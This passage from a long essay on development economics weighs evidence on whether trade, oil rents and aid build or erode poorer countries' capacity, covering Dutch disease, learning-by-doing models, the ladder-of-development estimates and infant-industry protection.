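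Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik attacked this line of research in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth* (2000). They showed that Frankel and Romer's effect faded once they accounted for distance from the equator, so the worry about climate and disease was serious. They also found that many measures of openness were measuring something else. For example, a popular index by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner classed a country as closed if it failed any one of five tests. Nearly all the index's power to predict growth came from the tests for a large black-market premium on foreign currency and a state monopoly on major exports, while tariffs added very little. A black-market premium is usually a sign of wider economic trouble, and the list of countries with export monopolies was nearly a list of African countries.

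The spread of air freight helps economists separate the effect of trade on income from the effect of latitude. As aircraft improved, trade became easier between countries that are close by air but far apart by sea. A country's latitude did not change, so economists can compare each country with its own past. They estimate that a 10% rise in trade raises income by roughly 5%. Aeroplanes also carry managers, investors and students, so the estimate covers more than trade in goods. This makes it less useful for tariff negotiations but suits the openness view, which concerns contact of all kinds.

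None of this shows what happens when a government changes its trade policy. *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin, 2025) reviews newer studies of that question. Some compare a country's growth before and after a reform. Others estimate how the country would have grown without the reform, using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of countries that had been growing similarly but did not reform. The review also covers studies of firms like those above. Irwin finds that reform raised growth by about 1.0–1.5 percentage points a year on average, and several studies put income 10–20% higher after a decade. These findings apply to developing countries that are behind the technological frontier and have substantial import barriers to remove.

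The effects vary widely around the average. Using synthetic controls, Andreas Billmeier and Tommaso Nannicini found gains in most regions but no significant effect from later reforms, many of them in Africa. Irwin lists rigid labour markets, scarce finance and poor services to industry as possible reasons, and thinks the question needs more research. It is important here because this debate is about weaker parties, such as countries that lack finance and reliable services.

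Governments also choose when to open up. Timothy Taylor points out in Conversable Economist's *How can one tell if openness to trade helps economic growth* (2024) that those that opened up probably expected to benefit soon and often carried out other reforms. India, for instance, was scrapping industrial licences while it cut tariffs. Such reforms probably account for some of the 1.0–1.5 points. An income 10–20% higher after ten years could also come from a one-time gain that took a decade to complete, with no lasting increase in how fast people learn. The evidence is good enough to reject Frank's claim that contact generally makes poor countries poorer, but it is weaker support for the claim that contact builds their capacity.

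### Who loses

Supporters of openness concede that some people lose. The cloth and grain example assumed that a weaver in the weaker country could become a farmer. Suppose one weaver can't, because she is 55 and has no land. She still makes 1 unit of cloth a year. Before trade, she could sell half of it for a unit of grain and keep the rest. After trade, cloth is worth half as much, so she must sell all of it to buy the same grain and has none left for herself. The farmer next door now gets twice as much cloth for the same amount of grain.

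In theory the winners gain enough to compensate the weaver and still be better off, but trade doesn't guarantee that they will compensate her. Workers also move more slowly in practice than in the example. Petia Topalova, a co-author of the Indian study, found that poverty fell more slowly in rural districts whose industries had lost more protection. Few people there moved to places or industries that were doing better. The same tariff cuts helped large manufacturers add products and held back some of the rural poor. The competition channel can't work without such losses, because production can't move to better firms unless worse ones shrink. Whether the country gains capacity depends on what work displaced workers like the weaver do next.

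### Two channels under threat

In the openness view, the largest gains from trade come from learning, and Goldberg and Ruta think that many countries may no longer be able to get them. South Korea's income per head grew by about 6% a year for three decades, an almost sixfold increase. Standard trade models don't predict growth this large, and Japan's gain from comparative advantage after it opened to trade was far smaller. Goldberg and Ruta therefore emphasize dynamic gains. Firms gained the scale to adopt modern technology and learned from foreign buyers and suppliers, while trade agreements committed governments to reforms in areas such as competition law.

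This is partly an argument by elimination. Learning through trade could account for any growth that trade models can't explain, but so could schooling, high investment or good government. David Atkin, Arnaud Costinot and Masao Fukui even estimate that trade slightly slows the growth of capability in most countries. Still, the successful countries clearly learned from foreigners and sold to them, and South Korea's shipyards probably couldn't have grown as they did on Korean orders alone.

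Goldberg and Ruta argue that access to rich markets and the sharing of knowledge are now under threat. Rich countries are using more industrial policy, and American support for semiconductors aims to bring production home rather than move it somewhere cheaper. Security concerns are making leading firms less willing to share technology. Foreign direct investment in emerging markets fell from $731 billion in 2019 to $435 billion in 2023. China runs large trade surpluses and is not replacing Western countries as a customer. Automation is a slower threat. Robots could technically do 64% of jobs in textiles, a traditional first step into industry, but the sector uses only 0.35 robots per million hours of labour, compared with 10.8 in car manufacturing. Services might offer poor countries another way to develop, but the fastest-growing service exports need skills that these countries lack.

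If they are right, the openness view has to accept what dependency writers have long maintained, that a weaker country can learn from a stronger one only as long as the stronger one allows it, and that the stronger one may stop once the weaker one becomes a competitor. But the weaker country keeps what it has already learned, which is a good reason to learn quickly.

This problem affects imported inputs less, because a government can cut its own tariffs whatever other countries do. Barattieri, Mattoo and Signoret (*Foreign Tariffs as Catalysts for Reform?*, 2026) estimate that developing countries would gain more than three times what they lose from higher foreign tariffs if they cut their own tariffs for all trading partners.

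## The view that unearned income does the damage

In the 1970s, oil exporters got a much higher price for their oil, as Prebisch had wanted for every exporter of raw materials. A decade later, the Arab oil states had new roads, free clinics and almost no taxes, and foreigners did much of the skilled work. According to *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987), oil brought in more than 90% of their government revenue but employed no more than 2–3% of their workers. The third view of exchange, which grew out of cases like these, holds that a weaker party builds capacity when it has to work for what it gets, and loses capacity or never acquires it when it gets money without working for it.

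Dependency writers worry about raw materials in general, and supporters of openness welcome most kinds of trade, but this third view treats coffee and crude oil differently. Coffee takes many workers to produce, and the proceeds go mostly to growers and traders, so a government that wants a share has to tax them. Oil takes few workers and pays the state directly. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, makes the same distinction and groups copper and other minerals with oil.

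### A government that can do without taxpayers

In economics, rent is income from owning something rather than from working or taking risks. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term rentier state for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. The Egyptian economist Beblawi added to the definition that only a few people produce the income and that the government is the main recipient. A country that lives on tourism therefore doesn't qualify, even if its beaches are the attraction, because much of the population has to cook, clean and drive for the tourists.

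To tax wages, a government needs records, honest collectors and ways to pursue evaders, which is why tax collection is a common measure of state capacity. The records are also useful for other things, such as planning schools. A tax-funded government also has a reason to make its citizens more productive. If it takes 20% of wages, a course that raises a nurse's pay by $1,000 a year brings in $200 a year. A government funded by oil gets no revenue from that course, and it needs only a contract and someone to count barrels at the port to collect its oil revenue.

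The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl generalised this in the 1990s, arguing that the source of a state's revenue shapes which organisations it builds and what it can later do. Peru is an early example. In the mid-nineteenth century it earned enough from guano, bird droppings sold to Europeans as fertiliser, to abolish a tax that fell most heavily on the poor. This relieved the poor, but it also let the state put off modernising its tax system while it borrowed heavily.

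The argument takes its model of normal development from Europe. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that European rulers built states largely by accident. They wanted to win wars, which they could not pay for long by plundering or selling their property, so they had to borrow and tax. To tax regularly, they had to replace local lords with their own officials. Taxation also gave them an interest in helping their subjects accumulate wealth. When subjects resisted, rulers had to offer them protection and accept limits on their own power. Spain's Habsburg kings, who had American silver and willing bankers, could delay these changes in their provinces. English kings had less outside money and built a stronger tax system earlier.

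Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and he warned against predicting the future of poor countries from Europe's past. His account shows how taxation could build a state, but not that taxation is the only way to build one.

This view makes two claims, one about accountability and one about capacity. The first is that people who pay no tax ask less of their rulers. Beblawi describes the budgets of the oil states as one-sided documents, in which governments promise spending and demand almost nothing in return. Ross adds that rulers can also use oil money to buy off opponents and keep independent groups, such as a business class, from forming. But he reports an objection from John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes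 had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. Jordan may be an exception, since one study found that demands for representation grew there in the 1980s as aid and money sent home by migrants fell.

Waterbury's objection weakens the claim about capacity much less, because a king who taxes his subjects and ignores their complaints still needs a tax office. A state may also gain one ability while it neglects another. Ross notes that rulers can spend oil money on soldiers and police, as Iran did with its army before the 1979 revolution. Coercion could then grow while taxation weakened. These are two of the three abilities that Hanson and Sigman distinguish, and a single score for state capacity might hardly change.

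Beblawi thought oil money also changed how citizens worked. Kuwait's government bought land from leading families for far more than its market value. It hired citizens who saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Foreign firms and tradespeople needed a local partner or sponsor, so a citizen could earn a share of a business just by lending it his name. Beblawi blamed a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work. His evidence is anecdotal, and the behaviour can be explained without a change in mentality, since most people would accept a good salary for just being in an office. The division of labour he describes matters more for capacity. Expatriates formed the core of the productive workforce, so people who might later leave got much of the practice.

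### How an inflow of money closes factories

The economic mechanism, called Dutch disease after the effects of natural gas on industry in the Netherlands, can operate even without bad government. The standard account, *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982), divides an economy into energy, manufactures and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactures, but the price of services depends on demand at home because services such as haircuts can't be imported.

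Imagine a country of 100 workers. Forty of them sew shirts in four factories of ten workers each, and each shirt sells on the world market for $2 more than its cloth costs. Each worker in the best factory makes 8 shirts a day, and those in the other three make 7, 5 and 4. The other 60 work in services and each do one job a day. People spend half their income on services and half on goods. Everyone earns $8 a day, which is what a worker in the weakest factory brings in.

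Now a foreign company finds oil. It pumps the oil without local labour and pays the government $230 a day, which the government hands out to citizens. They want more building work and haircuts, but the builders and barbers are already busy, so prices and wages in services rise. Factories have to match the higher wages to keep their staff, and they can't charge more for shirts, because foreign buyers would go elsewhere. When the wage reaches $9, the weakest factory loses $1 a day on every worker. It closes, and its ten workers move into services.

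| Per day | Before the oil money | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $8 | $9 |
| People making shirts | 40 | 30 |
| Shirts made | 240 | 200 |
| Service jobs done | 60 | 70 |
| Goods people can buy, counted in shirts | 240 | 315 |

People can now buy more goods and more services than before, while making fewer shirts. Corden and Neary call this the spending effect. If the oil company had also hired local workers, it would have drawn them directly out of factories and services. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. Where the oil industry employs 2–3% of workers, the spending effect probably matters far more.

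When only labour can move between industries, both effects shrink manufacturing. When machinery can move as well, the result is less certain. An oil industry that takes workers but no machines leaves more machines per worker for everyone else, which favours whichever uses more machinery, factories or services. If factories use more, they may grow. The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job has one. In a country with many unemployed people, an oil company could hire them without taking workers from factories.

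In Corden and Neary's model, the country does not lose capacity when the factory closes. Closing it is a sensible response to being richer, and the country could reopen it at the old productivity whenever the oil ran out.

### When the lost industry taught more

The harm arises when people learn by doing. Sweder van Wijnbergen pointed out in *The 'Dutch disease'* (1984) that technology tends to improve faster in industries that face foreign competition than in sheltered ones. If the improvement comes from experience, a country that makes fewer shirts for twenty years will be worse at making them when the oil is gone than if it had kept up production, while its foreign competitors will have had those twenty years of practice.

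That conclusion depends on an assumption which Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, brought into the open. Earlier models all found that an inflow of foreign money lowers productivity, and they all assumed that only export industries generate learning. Torvik allowed services to teach as well, and allowed know-how to spill over between the two. Let $n$ be the share of workers in services, and let $v$ and $u$ measure how much people learn from working in exports and in services. A fraction $d_X$ of what export workers learn is useful in services, and a fraction $d_S$ of what service workers learn is useful in exports. Productivity in services and exports then grows at the rates

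$$g_S = un + d_X v(1-n), \qquad g_X = v(1-n) + d_S un$$

Suppose that $v$ is 4%, $u$ is 1% and half of all learning spills over. When ten of the 100 workers leave shirts for services, services gain 0.1 points of yearly growth from the newcomers' practice but lose 0.2 points of spillover from exports. Services therefore improve more slowly, and exports lose 0.35 points. If $u$ is 3% instead, services gain 0.1 points overall and exports lose 0.25. For exports to benefit too, $u$ would have to be more than twice $v$.

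(In the version of Torvik's model that settles down, workers eventually drift back to exports, so the inflow permanently changes how productive the country is but not how fast it grows in the long run.)

A shift out of manufacturing therefore harms capacity only if people learned more from the shrinking work, counting spillovers, than they do from the work that replaced it. Replacing engineers with barbers would fit that description, but replacing fish packers with hospital technicians would not. Knowing that the shrinking work was in an export industry isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

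Workers can also learn from producing oil. *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered* (Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik 2019) adds a third group of workers to the model, those who supply services to the oil fields. Norway once had a sizeable textile industry, and oil-related work took its place. Textile work is unlikely to have taught Norwegians more than operating in deep, stormy water did. Foreign companies ran the fields at first, but the government insisted on national participation, and Norwegian engineers adapted what they knew from shipbuilding until they could sell their expertise abroad.

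The model separates two ways an oil country can become richer. A rise in the oil price brings money without extra work, whereas opening a new field brings both. In Norwegian data, productivity in most industries rose after increases in oil activity but not after increases in the price. This is close to what the third view predicts, and it means that any harm comes from money that arrives without work rather than from oil in general.

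### Aid and oil

In Torvik's model, foreign aid and oil money are the same thing, a gift of foreign currency. If the $230 a day in the shirt example came from a donor, every number in the table would stay the same. The political argument also applies to aid, since a government can run its clinics on a grant without taxing anyone. Beblawi called poorer Arab states semi-rentier because they lived partly on aid, canal fees and pipeline charges, and some writers now extend the idea to revenue from AI. Yet researchers long expected oil and aid to have opposite effects. *Oil Nontax Revenue and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* points out that one well-known study examined whether oil hinders democracy and another examined whether aid promotes it.

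An oil company mostly wants access to the oil, while a donor usually wants to see what its money has bought, so donors may do some of the checking that taxpayers would otherwise do. But Bräutigam (2000), in *Aid Dependence and Governance*, argues that donors tend to bring their own accountants and reporting systems, so good accounting stays inside the donor's project while the rest of the ministry carries on as before. Officials also learn to please the donor. Beblawi observed that American aid to Egypt had created a flourishing business for consultants who prepared proposals for more aid.

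Donors also supply people, whereas a government with oil money has to choose to hire them. A foreign adviser may train her local colleagues, or she may write the budget herself because it is quicker. Projects can also hire away the best staff. If an accountant leaves a ministry that pays her $300 a month for a donor's project that pays $1,500, the country has as many accountants as before, but the ministry is less able to keep its books. Bräutigam defines aid dependence as a state's inability to perform many core functions without foreign money and expertise. By that definition, a government could receive a lot of aid without depending on it.

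The threat of losing aid could push a government to prepare to do without it, but only if the government believes the threat. Bräutigam thinks governments used to large amounts of aid often expect donors to rescue them, and so take more risks with their budgets. Aid can also discourage a state from getting better at collecting taxes, because it may lose some of its aid if it does. Oil doesn't create this incentive, since the revenue doesn't depend on how competent the state is.

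Aid may cause less Dutch disease than the same amount of oil money, depending on what it buys. Vaccines from abroad put no pressure on local wages, and neither does a foreign consultant who spends her salary in her own country. But local staff get no practice from the consultant's work unless they work with her. Paul Collier, a British economist, compared the two kinds of income in *Is Aid Oil?* (2006) and found that oil revenue had been markedly less successful in Africa than aid. He concluded that donors' much-criticised ways of delivering aid had added a good deal of value.

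### What the money could build

The obvious objection to the third view is that money pays for teachers, judges and tax inspectors, and a poor country that has to fund them from its own taxes may have very few. Even Beblawi conceded that public services in the oil states were usually adequate and sometimes excellent. In *Aid 'dependency'*, Collier also disputes the comparison between aid and welfare payments that discourage work. He finds that any such effect is negligible across a whole nation, and that aid may even encourage work by letting governments cut damaging taxes.

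This objection is right about what the money makes possible, but the third view is about whether a government will choose to do it. Building a tax office takes years, angers people who don't want to pay taxes, and may benefit only the next president. A government short of money may have to build one anyway, while a government with oil revenue can put it off.

Most defenders of the third view now say that the outcome depends on the institutions in place when the money arrives. Bjørnland and her co-authors cite evidence that natural resources raise income in countries with strong institutions and lower it in countries with weak ones. They suggest that a domestic oil service industry could explain the difference. Local firms are more likely to learn the technical work where institutions are strong, while countries with weak institutions, such as Angola and Venezuela, usually import the technical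 services and are left mainly with the spending effect.

It is plausible that the damage from unearned income depends on a country's institutions, but this argument can become circular. If the income itself weakens institutions, then weak institutions in an oil state thirty years after the discovery could be a cause of its troubles or a result of the oil. Researchers need to measure institutions before the income starts, as they could in Norway, which had a working state and skilled shipbuilders when it struck oil in 1969.

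Countries may not need strong institutions at the start, though. Taiwan and Botswana both had weak ones when aid began, and Bräutigam credits them with using the aid to build central government bodies that could manage the donors. Both also had capable leaders and encouraged exports, so they were preparing to earn their own foreign currency while donors were still supplying it.

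## Does trade move weaker countries out of the work that teaches most?

Cheap imports can close a shirt factory, as oil money can, and the harm to capacity again depends on whether people learned more there than they do in their next work. Dependency theorists expect trade to leave weaker countries with the work people learn least from, while advocates of openness expect foreign markets to draw those countries into work people learn more from. Economists had models of how trade could have these effects long before they had good evidence of how often it did.

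### Practice and lock-in

The cloth and grain example took each country's skills as fixed. In models of learning by doing, skills depend on what people have been making. *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences* (Krugman, 1987) presents one in which trade tends to lock countries into what they already do. A country that starts out good at cloth makes more cloth, gets more practice and becomes better still. A temporary loss, such as one caused by Dutch disease, can then become permanent.

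An example shows how lock-in can affect income. Suppose a country spends half its income on cloth and half on grain. Trade raises its real income by 10% at once, but the country gives up weaving for farming, where its workers have nothing left to learn. If it had stayed closed, its weavers would have become 3% more productive each year. Since cloth is half of what people buy, real income would have grown by about 1.5% a year.

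| Year | Income if closed | Income if trading, cloth price unchanged | Income if trading, imported cloth 3% cheaper each year | Cloth a worker could make if closed | Cloth a worker could make if trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 109 | 110 | 120 | 119 | 100 |
| 7 | 111 | 110 | 122 | 123 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 110 | 148 | 181 | 100 |

If the price of imported cloth never changes, the closed country overtakes the trading one in the seventh year. But if foreign weavers also improve by 3% a year and pass the gains on as lower prices, the trading country stays ahead permanently. It never learns to make cloth, though this matters little as long as the imports continue.

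Income and capacity can therefore diverge for decades. If the imports stopped in year 20, the trading country's income would fall from 148 to 100, or lower if its old weavers had forgotten the trade, while the closed country's would still be 135. Prebisch's argument about prices matters here because it concerned whether the stronger side passes on its productivity gains. Cheaper cloth can compensate the weaker country for what it doesn't learn, but it doesn't build the country's capacity to make cloth.

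### Why the weaker side might get the work with less to learn

The example assumed that workers learn from weaving but not from farming, and most early models made the same kind of assumption. In *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade*, Young (1991) wanted to explain how countries end up in work that teaches or work that doesn't. He assumed that workers eventually learn all there is to know about making a product, and that what they learn along the way helps them make other products they haven't yet mastered.

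A weaker country might have mastered making shirts and still be learning to make bicycles, while a stronger country has mastered both and is learning to make cars. When they trade, the weaker country can sell shirts for less because its wages are low, but the stronger country's long experience lets it sell bicycles for less. The stronger country gives up shirts, which it had nothing left to learn from, and moves more workers into making cars. The weaker country makes more shirts and gives up bicycles, its best source of new skills.

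In Young's model, a closed country always has half its workers in products with something left to learn. Trade lowers that share in the weaker country, or at best leaves it alone, and does the reverse in the stronger one. If $s$ is the share and $L$ is the size of the workforce in the model's units, output per head grows at the rate

$$g = 2s^2L$$

The share of people who are learning affects growth in two ways. When fewer people are learning, they learn less in total, and what they learn improves a smaller part of the country's output. If trade cuts the share from a half to a quarter, growth falls by three-quarters.

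The formula includes the workforce because having more workers gives everyone more practice. Taken literally, it implies that India should learn more than 200 times as fast as Denmark, which is absurd. Many of Young's results depend on population. In the model, if two countries are the same size and one gets a tiny lead, perhaps from a brief subsidy, the gap grows without limit. The weaker country can overtake only if it has far more people and starts close behind.

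Its consumers may still gain from trade. Young found that a small country that trades with a huge, fast-learning one is better off even though it learns more slowly, because it gets better and cheaper goods every year, as in the fourth column of the table. A populous country that can't catch up will probably do worse than it would have alone, because it gives up a lot of its own learning in return for progress in a smaller partner.

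Stokey (1991), in *Human Capital, Product Quality, and Growth*, found a related result for education. In her model, people invest in skills, later generations benefit from those investments, and more skilled workers make better goods. A small country far behind the rest of the world invests less in skills under free trade than it would alone, presumably in part because people can import the better goods instead of learning to make them. But Stokey found the same for a small, very advanced country, so trade doesn't always favour the more advanced country.

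South Korea is hard to explain with Young's model because it caught up in many industries even though it was smaller than the United States and Japan and started far behind both. Young suggested adding a middle group of countries to the model. A small country slightly ahead of other poor ones would move quickly through products that offered much to learn, and the rest would follow into the industries it left. He thought this roughly fitted East Asia and the later growth of manufacturing in Thailand and the Philippines, but he did not formalize it.

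Another answer is that knowledge crosses borders, a possibility Young had ruled out. In a survey of this research, Grossman and Helpman emphasise that trade's effect on technical progress depends on how far know-how spreads. If a Korean engineer can learn from an American factory, her country's skills no longer depend only on what it makes.

These models show that trade could slow learning in weaker countries, but they are poor evidence that it does. Young himself called most empirical work on learning by doing "remarkably sloppy" because it rarely separated practice from investment, research and changes in design. He did cite a study of oil refining in which costs fell by 1.5% a year while firms introduced new processes and by 4.5% a year as they later improved them. So using a technology can matter more than getting it. But nobody had a good way to tell which of hundreds of products producers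 learned the most from making.

### A ladder that could lift every country

People who work on development often picture countries on a ladder of products, with underwear near the bottom and medicines near the top. Atkin, Costinot and Fukui (2025) turned this picture into a model and tested it in *Globalization and the Ladder of Development*. In their model, products differ in complexity and countries differ in capability, which determines what they can make. The complexity of what a country makes then affects how fast its capability grows.

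Surprisingly, their theory implies that trade can raise capability almost everywhere at once. Suppose a country employs equal numbers of people making underwear and medicines, and that making medicines teaches more. If 100 foreign countries export underwear and only ten export medicines, opening up to trade will destroy more jobs in underwear than in medicines, so a larger share of the remaining workers will make medicines. The same happens in every country that can make medicines. In countries that can make only underwear, trade doesn't raise capability this way, but it doesn't lower it either.

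If 100 countries export medicines and ten export underwear, by the same reasoning trade instead moves workers towards making underwear. The effect of trade on capability therefore depends on whether the products people learn most from making face more or less foreign competition. All countries can gain or all can lose, whereas in Young's model the stronger country learns faster and the weaker one more slowly.

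### Working out what is complex

Atkin and colleagues measured the complexity of products without relying on opinions about which industries are advanced. They used United Nations trade records for 146 countries and 715 manufactured products from 1962 to 2014. For each product, they recorded whether a country sold more than $100,000 worth (at 2010 prices) to each possible buyer in each year. They assumed that capable countries are relatively more likely to export complex products.

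Suppose that American firms sell medicines to 80% of other countries and underwear to 50%, while Bangladeshi firms sell medicines to 10% and underwear to 60%. The United States is 30 points more likely to export medicines than underwear, and Bangladesh is 50 points less likely. The difference between the two, 80 points, indicates that medicines are more complex, provided we already know that the United States is more capable. In symbols, if $\pi$ is the share of buyers a country reaches, $n$ is complexity and $N$ is capability,

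$$n_{med} - n_{und} = \frac{(\pi^{US}_{med} - \pi^{US}_{und}) - (\pi^{BD}_{med} - \pi^{BD}_{und})}{N_{US} - N_{BD}}$$

Capability and complexity each have to be estimated from the other, so they began by treating a group of rich countries, the G-10, as the capable ones and used them to estimate each product's complexity. They then used those estimates to calculate every country's capability, used the new capabilities to revise complexity, and repeated this until neither changed. The choice of starting group made no difference unless they chose the countries at random.

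The results mostly look sensible. Medicines, chemicals and cars are among the most complex products, and underwear, wood panels and plastic ornaments are among the least. South Korea's capability rose quickly from the 1960s to the 1990s and Thailand's rose later, while Ghana started far behind and, if anything, fell further back. But the ten least complex products also include aircraft tyres, which are surely harder to make than underwear. One explanation is that very few countries export them. When few countries export a product, capable countries can't be much more likely than others to export it, so this method tends to give it a low score.

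### What other countries' entry into the WTO showed

The next step was to find out whether making more complex products raises a country's capability. Atkin and colleagues related its capability five years later to the average complexity of its exports, $S$:

$$N_{t+5} = \beta S_t + \varphi N_t + \text{country and year effects} + \text{error}$$

An ordinary regression gives a very small $\beta$ of 0.009. But governments influence what their countries make, and some do it badly. A corrupt government may subsidise a car factory owned by the president's cousin while it neglects the schools. The country's exports would then become more complex while its capability suffered, and the regression would understate how much making cars adds to capability.

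To get around this, they used other countries' entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor as their instrument. Members generally charge each other lower tariffs, so a new member takes customers from countries that sell similar goods in the same markets. When China joined in 2001, it competed with the relatively complex exports of Ghana and Bangladesh and the relatively simple exports of Italy, South Korea and Thailand. Neither Ghana nor Italy chose when China would join. If countries learn more from making complex products, Ghana's capability should then have grown more slowly and Italy's faster.

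Entries of this kind had that effect on average, and the estimate of $\beta$ rose to 0.279. This is large enough that moving a country from the 25th to the 75th percentile of export complexity raises its capability by about four-fifths of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of capability. Capability fades slowly, with $\varphi$ at 0.856, so a permanent change in what a country makes would eventually have about seven times its five-year effect. The estimates were similar for poor and rich countries, at 0.214 and 0.239.

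The 0.279 estimate is uncertain, partly because WTO entries predict changes in other countries' exports only moderately well. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is about 8.8, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A weak instrument tends to pull an estimate towards the ordinary regression's result, which here is close to zero, so the weakness is more likely to have shrunk the estimate than inflated it. But it also makes the margin of error unreliable, and even at face value the range is wide, from roughly 0.11 to 0.45.

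The timing of countries' entry into the WTO might also have been related to other countries' prospects. Richer countries tended to join earlier, for example. Atkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 alternative histories of who joined when, taking this into account, and removed the part of the instrument that could be predicted from those histories. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.311.

Measuring capability from exports is a bigger concern than the timing, because a country that loses customers can look less capable even if its workers are as skilled as before. Atkin and colleagues checked for this by leaving out every country that joined during the period, since the method should then cancel out the direct effect of lost customers on measured capability. The estimate rose to 0.466, though with a weaker instrument. They also replaced capability with income per head, which is not inferred from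 exports, and found that countries pushed into simpler products later had lower incomes. This result offers some support, but losing customers for its best products could make a country poorer even if its workers kept their skills.

### The most instructive products are the most crowded

Complex products do seem to teach more, as the hopeful version of the ladder requires. But it also requires trade to move workers into those products, and trade tends to move them out. This is because more countries export complex products than simple ones, and the exporters of complex products sell them to more places.

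Part of this pattern may come from the method, which tends to give a low complexity score to anything that few countries export. Atkin and colleagues tried reversing the definition, so that complex products were those that fewer countries export. On that measure, making complex products lowered later capability, with an estimate of −0.397. The labels had swapped, but countries still learned more from making the products that faced more foreign competition. They don't know why, but perhaps many governments have promoted the same industries or wanted their countries to be self-sufficient in them.

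To estimate how much capability countries have lost this way, they used their model to simulate how each country would have developed if it had stopped trading in 1962. Every five years, the simulation used the country's capability to calculate which products it could make, then how many people would work on each, and then its capability five years later. Nearly every country ended up with higher capability without trade than with it.

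The effect on consumption is much smaller than that sounds. A country that consumes 100 with trade might consume 70 if it closed its borders and kept the same capability, so the gain from trade would seem to be 30. But if it had been closed since 1962, it would have learned more and might consume 72.5, so the gain is really 27.5. For the median country, the lost learning lowers the gains from trade by about 2.5% of consumption. The average loss is 8.4%, because a few countries, mostly very poor ones, lose far more. Trade is still worth having in all but a very small number of countries.

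The size of this result depends more on the model's assumptions than its direction does. With the opposite measure of complexity, 86% of countries still lose some learning, but the median loss is only 0.2%. When the model includes trade in parts and materials, every country loses and the median loss rises to 3%.

No country in the data closed its borders for fifty years, so all these figures depend on the model. The simulation also assumes that an isolated South Korea would still have had everything else that raised its capability, including anything its engineers learned from foreign machines and foreign customers. The calculation therefore isolates one effect of trade, the change in what people work on. It doesn't show whether countries gain more capability from imported ideas, the benefit supporters of openness mostly have in mind, than they lose from missed practice.

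### China and the countries below it

Poor countries have had to compete with China as it rose, so a more practical question is whether Ghana or Bangladesh would have followed South Korea without that competition. Atkin and colleagues reran their model with China cut off from world trade from 1992 onwards and compared the results with what happened.

Most countries gained from China's rise, almost entirely because they could buy cheaper goods and sell to a large new market. China's rise caused more countries to lose capability than to gain it, but for most of those that lost it, the resulting loss of consumption was close to zero. The exceptions were a few African countries. Equally poor South Asian countries lost much less, so poverty alone can't explain the African losses.

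China competed with these African countries in the more complex products they exported, and it bought their least complex ones. Suppose a country makes simple metal tools and sawn wood. It loses foreign customers to Chinese toolmakers while Chinese builders buy its wood, so workers move from tools to wood. These countries also made few products to begin with, so losing the ability to make even a handful was a large proportional loss. The statistical support for this explanation is modest. A country's learning losses have a correlation of about 0.26 with its exposure to competition from new WTO members and 0.24 with the simplicity of its exports to China. Each factor accounts for only 6 or 7% of the differences in learning losses between countries.

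This is close to what dependency writers feared, though the stronger partner was itself poor when the period began. A government that looked only at what its people could buy would usually have welcomed the new trade, and would usually have been right to, but it would have missed what was happening to the tool workshops.

Closing the borders would still leave nearly every country worse off. The underlying problem in the model is that firms making complex products create skills that other firms later use, but ignore this benefit when deciding how many people to hire. That problem would exist even without trade, and the direct remedy is to subsidise employment in the products that teach most. But one country's subsidies make competition in those products tougher for other countries. If rich countries all subsidise medicines, a poor country just learning to make them will find it harder to continue.

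## Does temporary shelter from stronger competitors build lasting capacity?

A government that subsidises a new industry or keeps foreign rivals out usually promises that the help will be temporary. Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany both wanted to shelter their countries' young cotton industries from Britain's until manufacturers had learned the work. This is called the infant-industry argument.

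Suppose imported yarn costs $10 a kilo and a country's own factories can spin it for $14. Each year of practice would cut their cost by $1, but without help they sell nothing, get no practice and stay at $14. A $4 tariff lets them start. If they compete with each other, so that prices follow costs, someone who buys a kilo a year pays an extra $4 in the first year, then $3, $2 and $1, or $10 in total. If the cost keeps falling until it reaches $8, the buyer recovers that $10 by the eleventh year.

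Economists usually judge such schemes by two tests. John Stuart Mill's test requires the industry to eventually survive without help, so factories whose cost stayed at $11 would fail. Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, added that the later gains must exceed the cost of the shelter. Factories whose cost stopped falling at $10 would pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's, because they could compete with imports but buyers would never get their $10 back. Bastable's test is about what people can consume, so a government that mainly wants to be able to make yarn if imports stop might accept the loss.

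The case for shelter also requires a reason the factories can't manage alone. An owner who expects her costs to fall to $8 a kilo could borrow to cover the early losses, unless lenders refuse or the workers she trains take their know-how to her rivals. Even then, a tariff is a clumsy remedy, because a subsidy of $4 a kilo would keep the factories just as busy while buyers went on paying $10, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

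The argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to shelter, often at the industries' own request. A sheltered industry that thrives might have thrived anyway, and a failure could mean either that the idea is wrong or that the government carried it out badly.

### Cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) studies a case in which war sheltered French cotton spinners from British competition. Her 2015 draft gives the details. In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year, compared with 85 million in Bengal. Then British inventors mechanised spinning. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early machine that spun many threads at once, and France had 900. The French had blueprints and a few English and Irish engineers, but British law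 banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers, so few French spinners could learn from anyone with experience. French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

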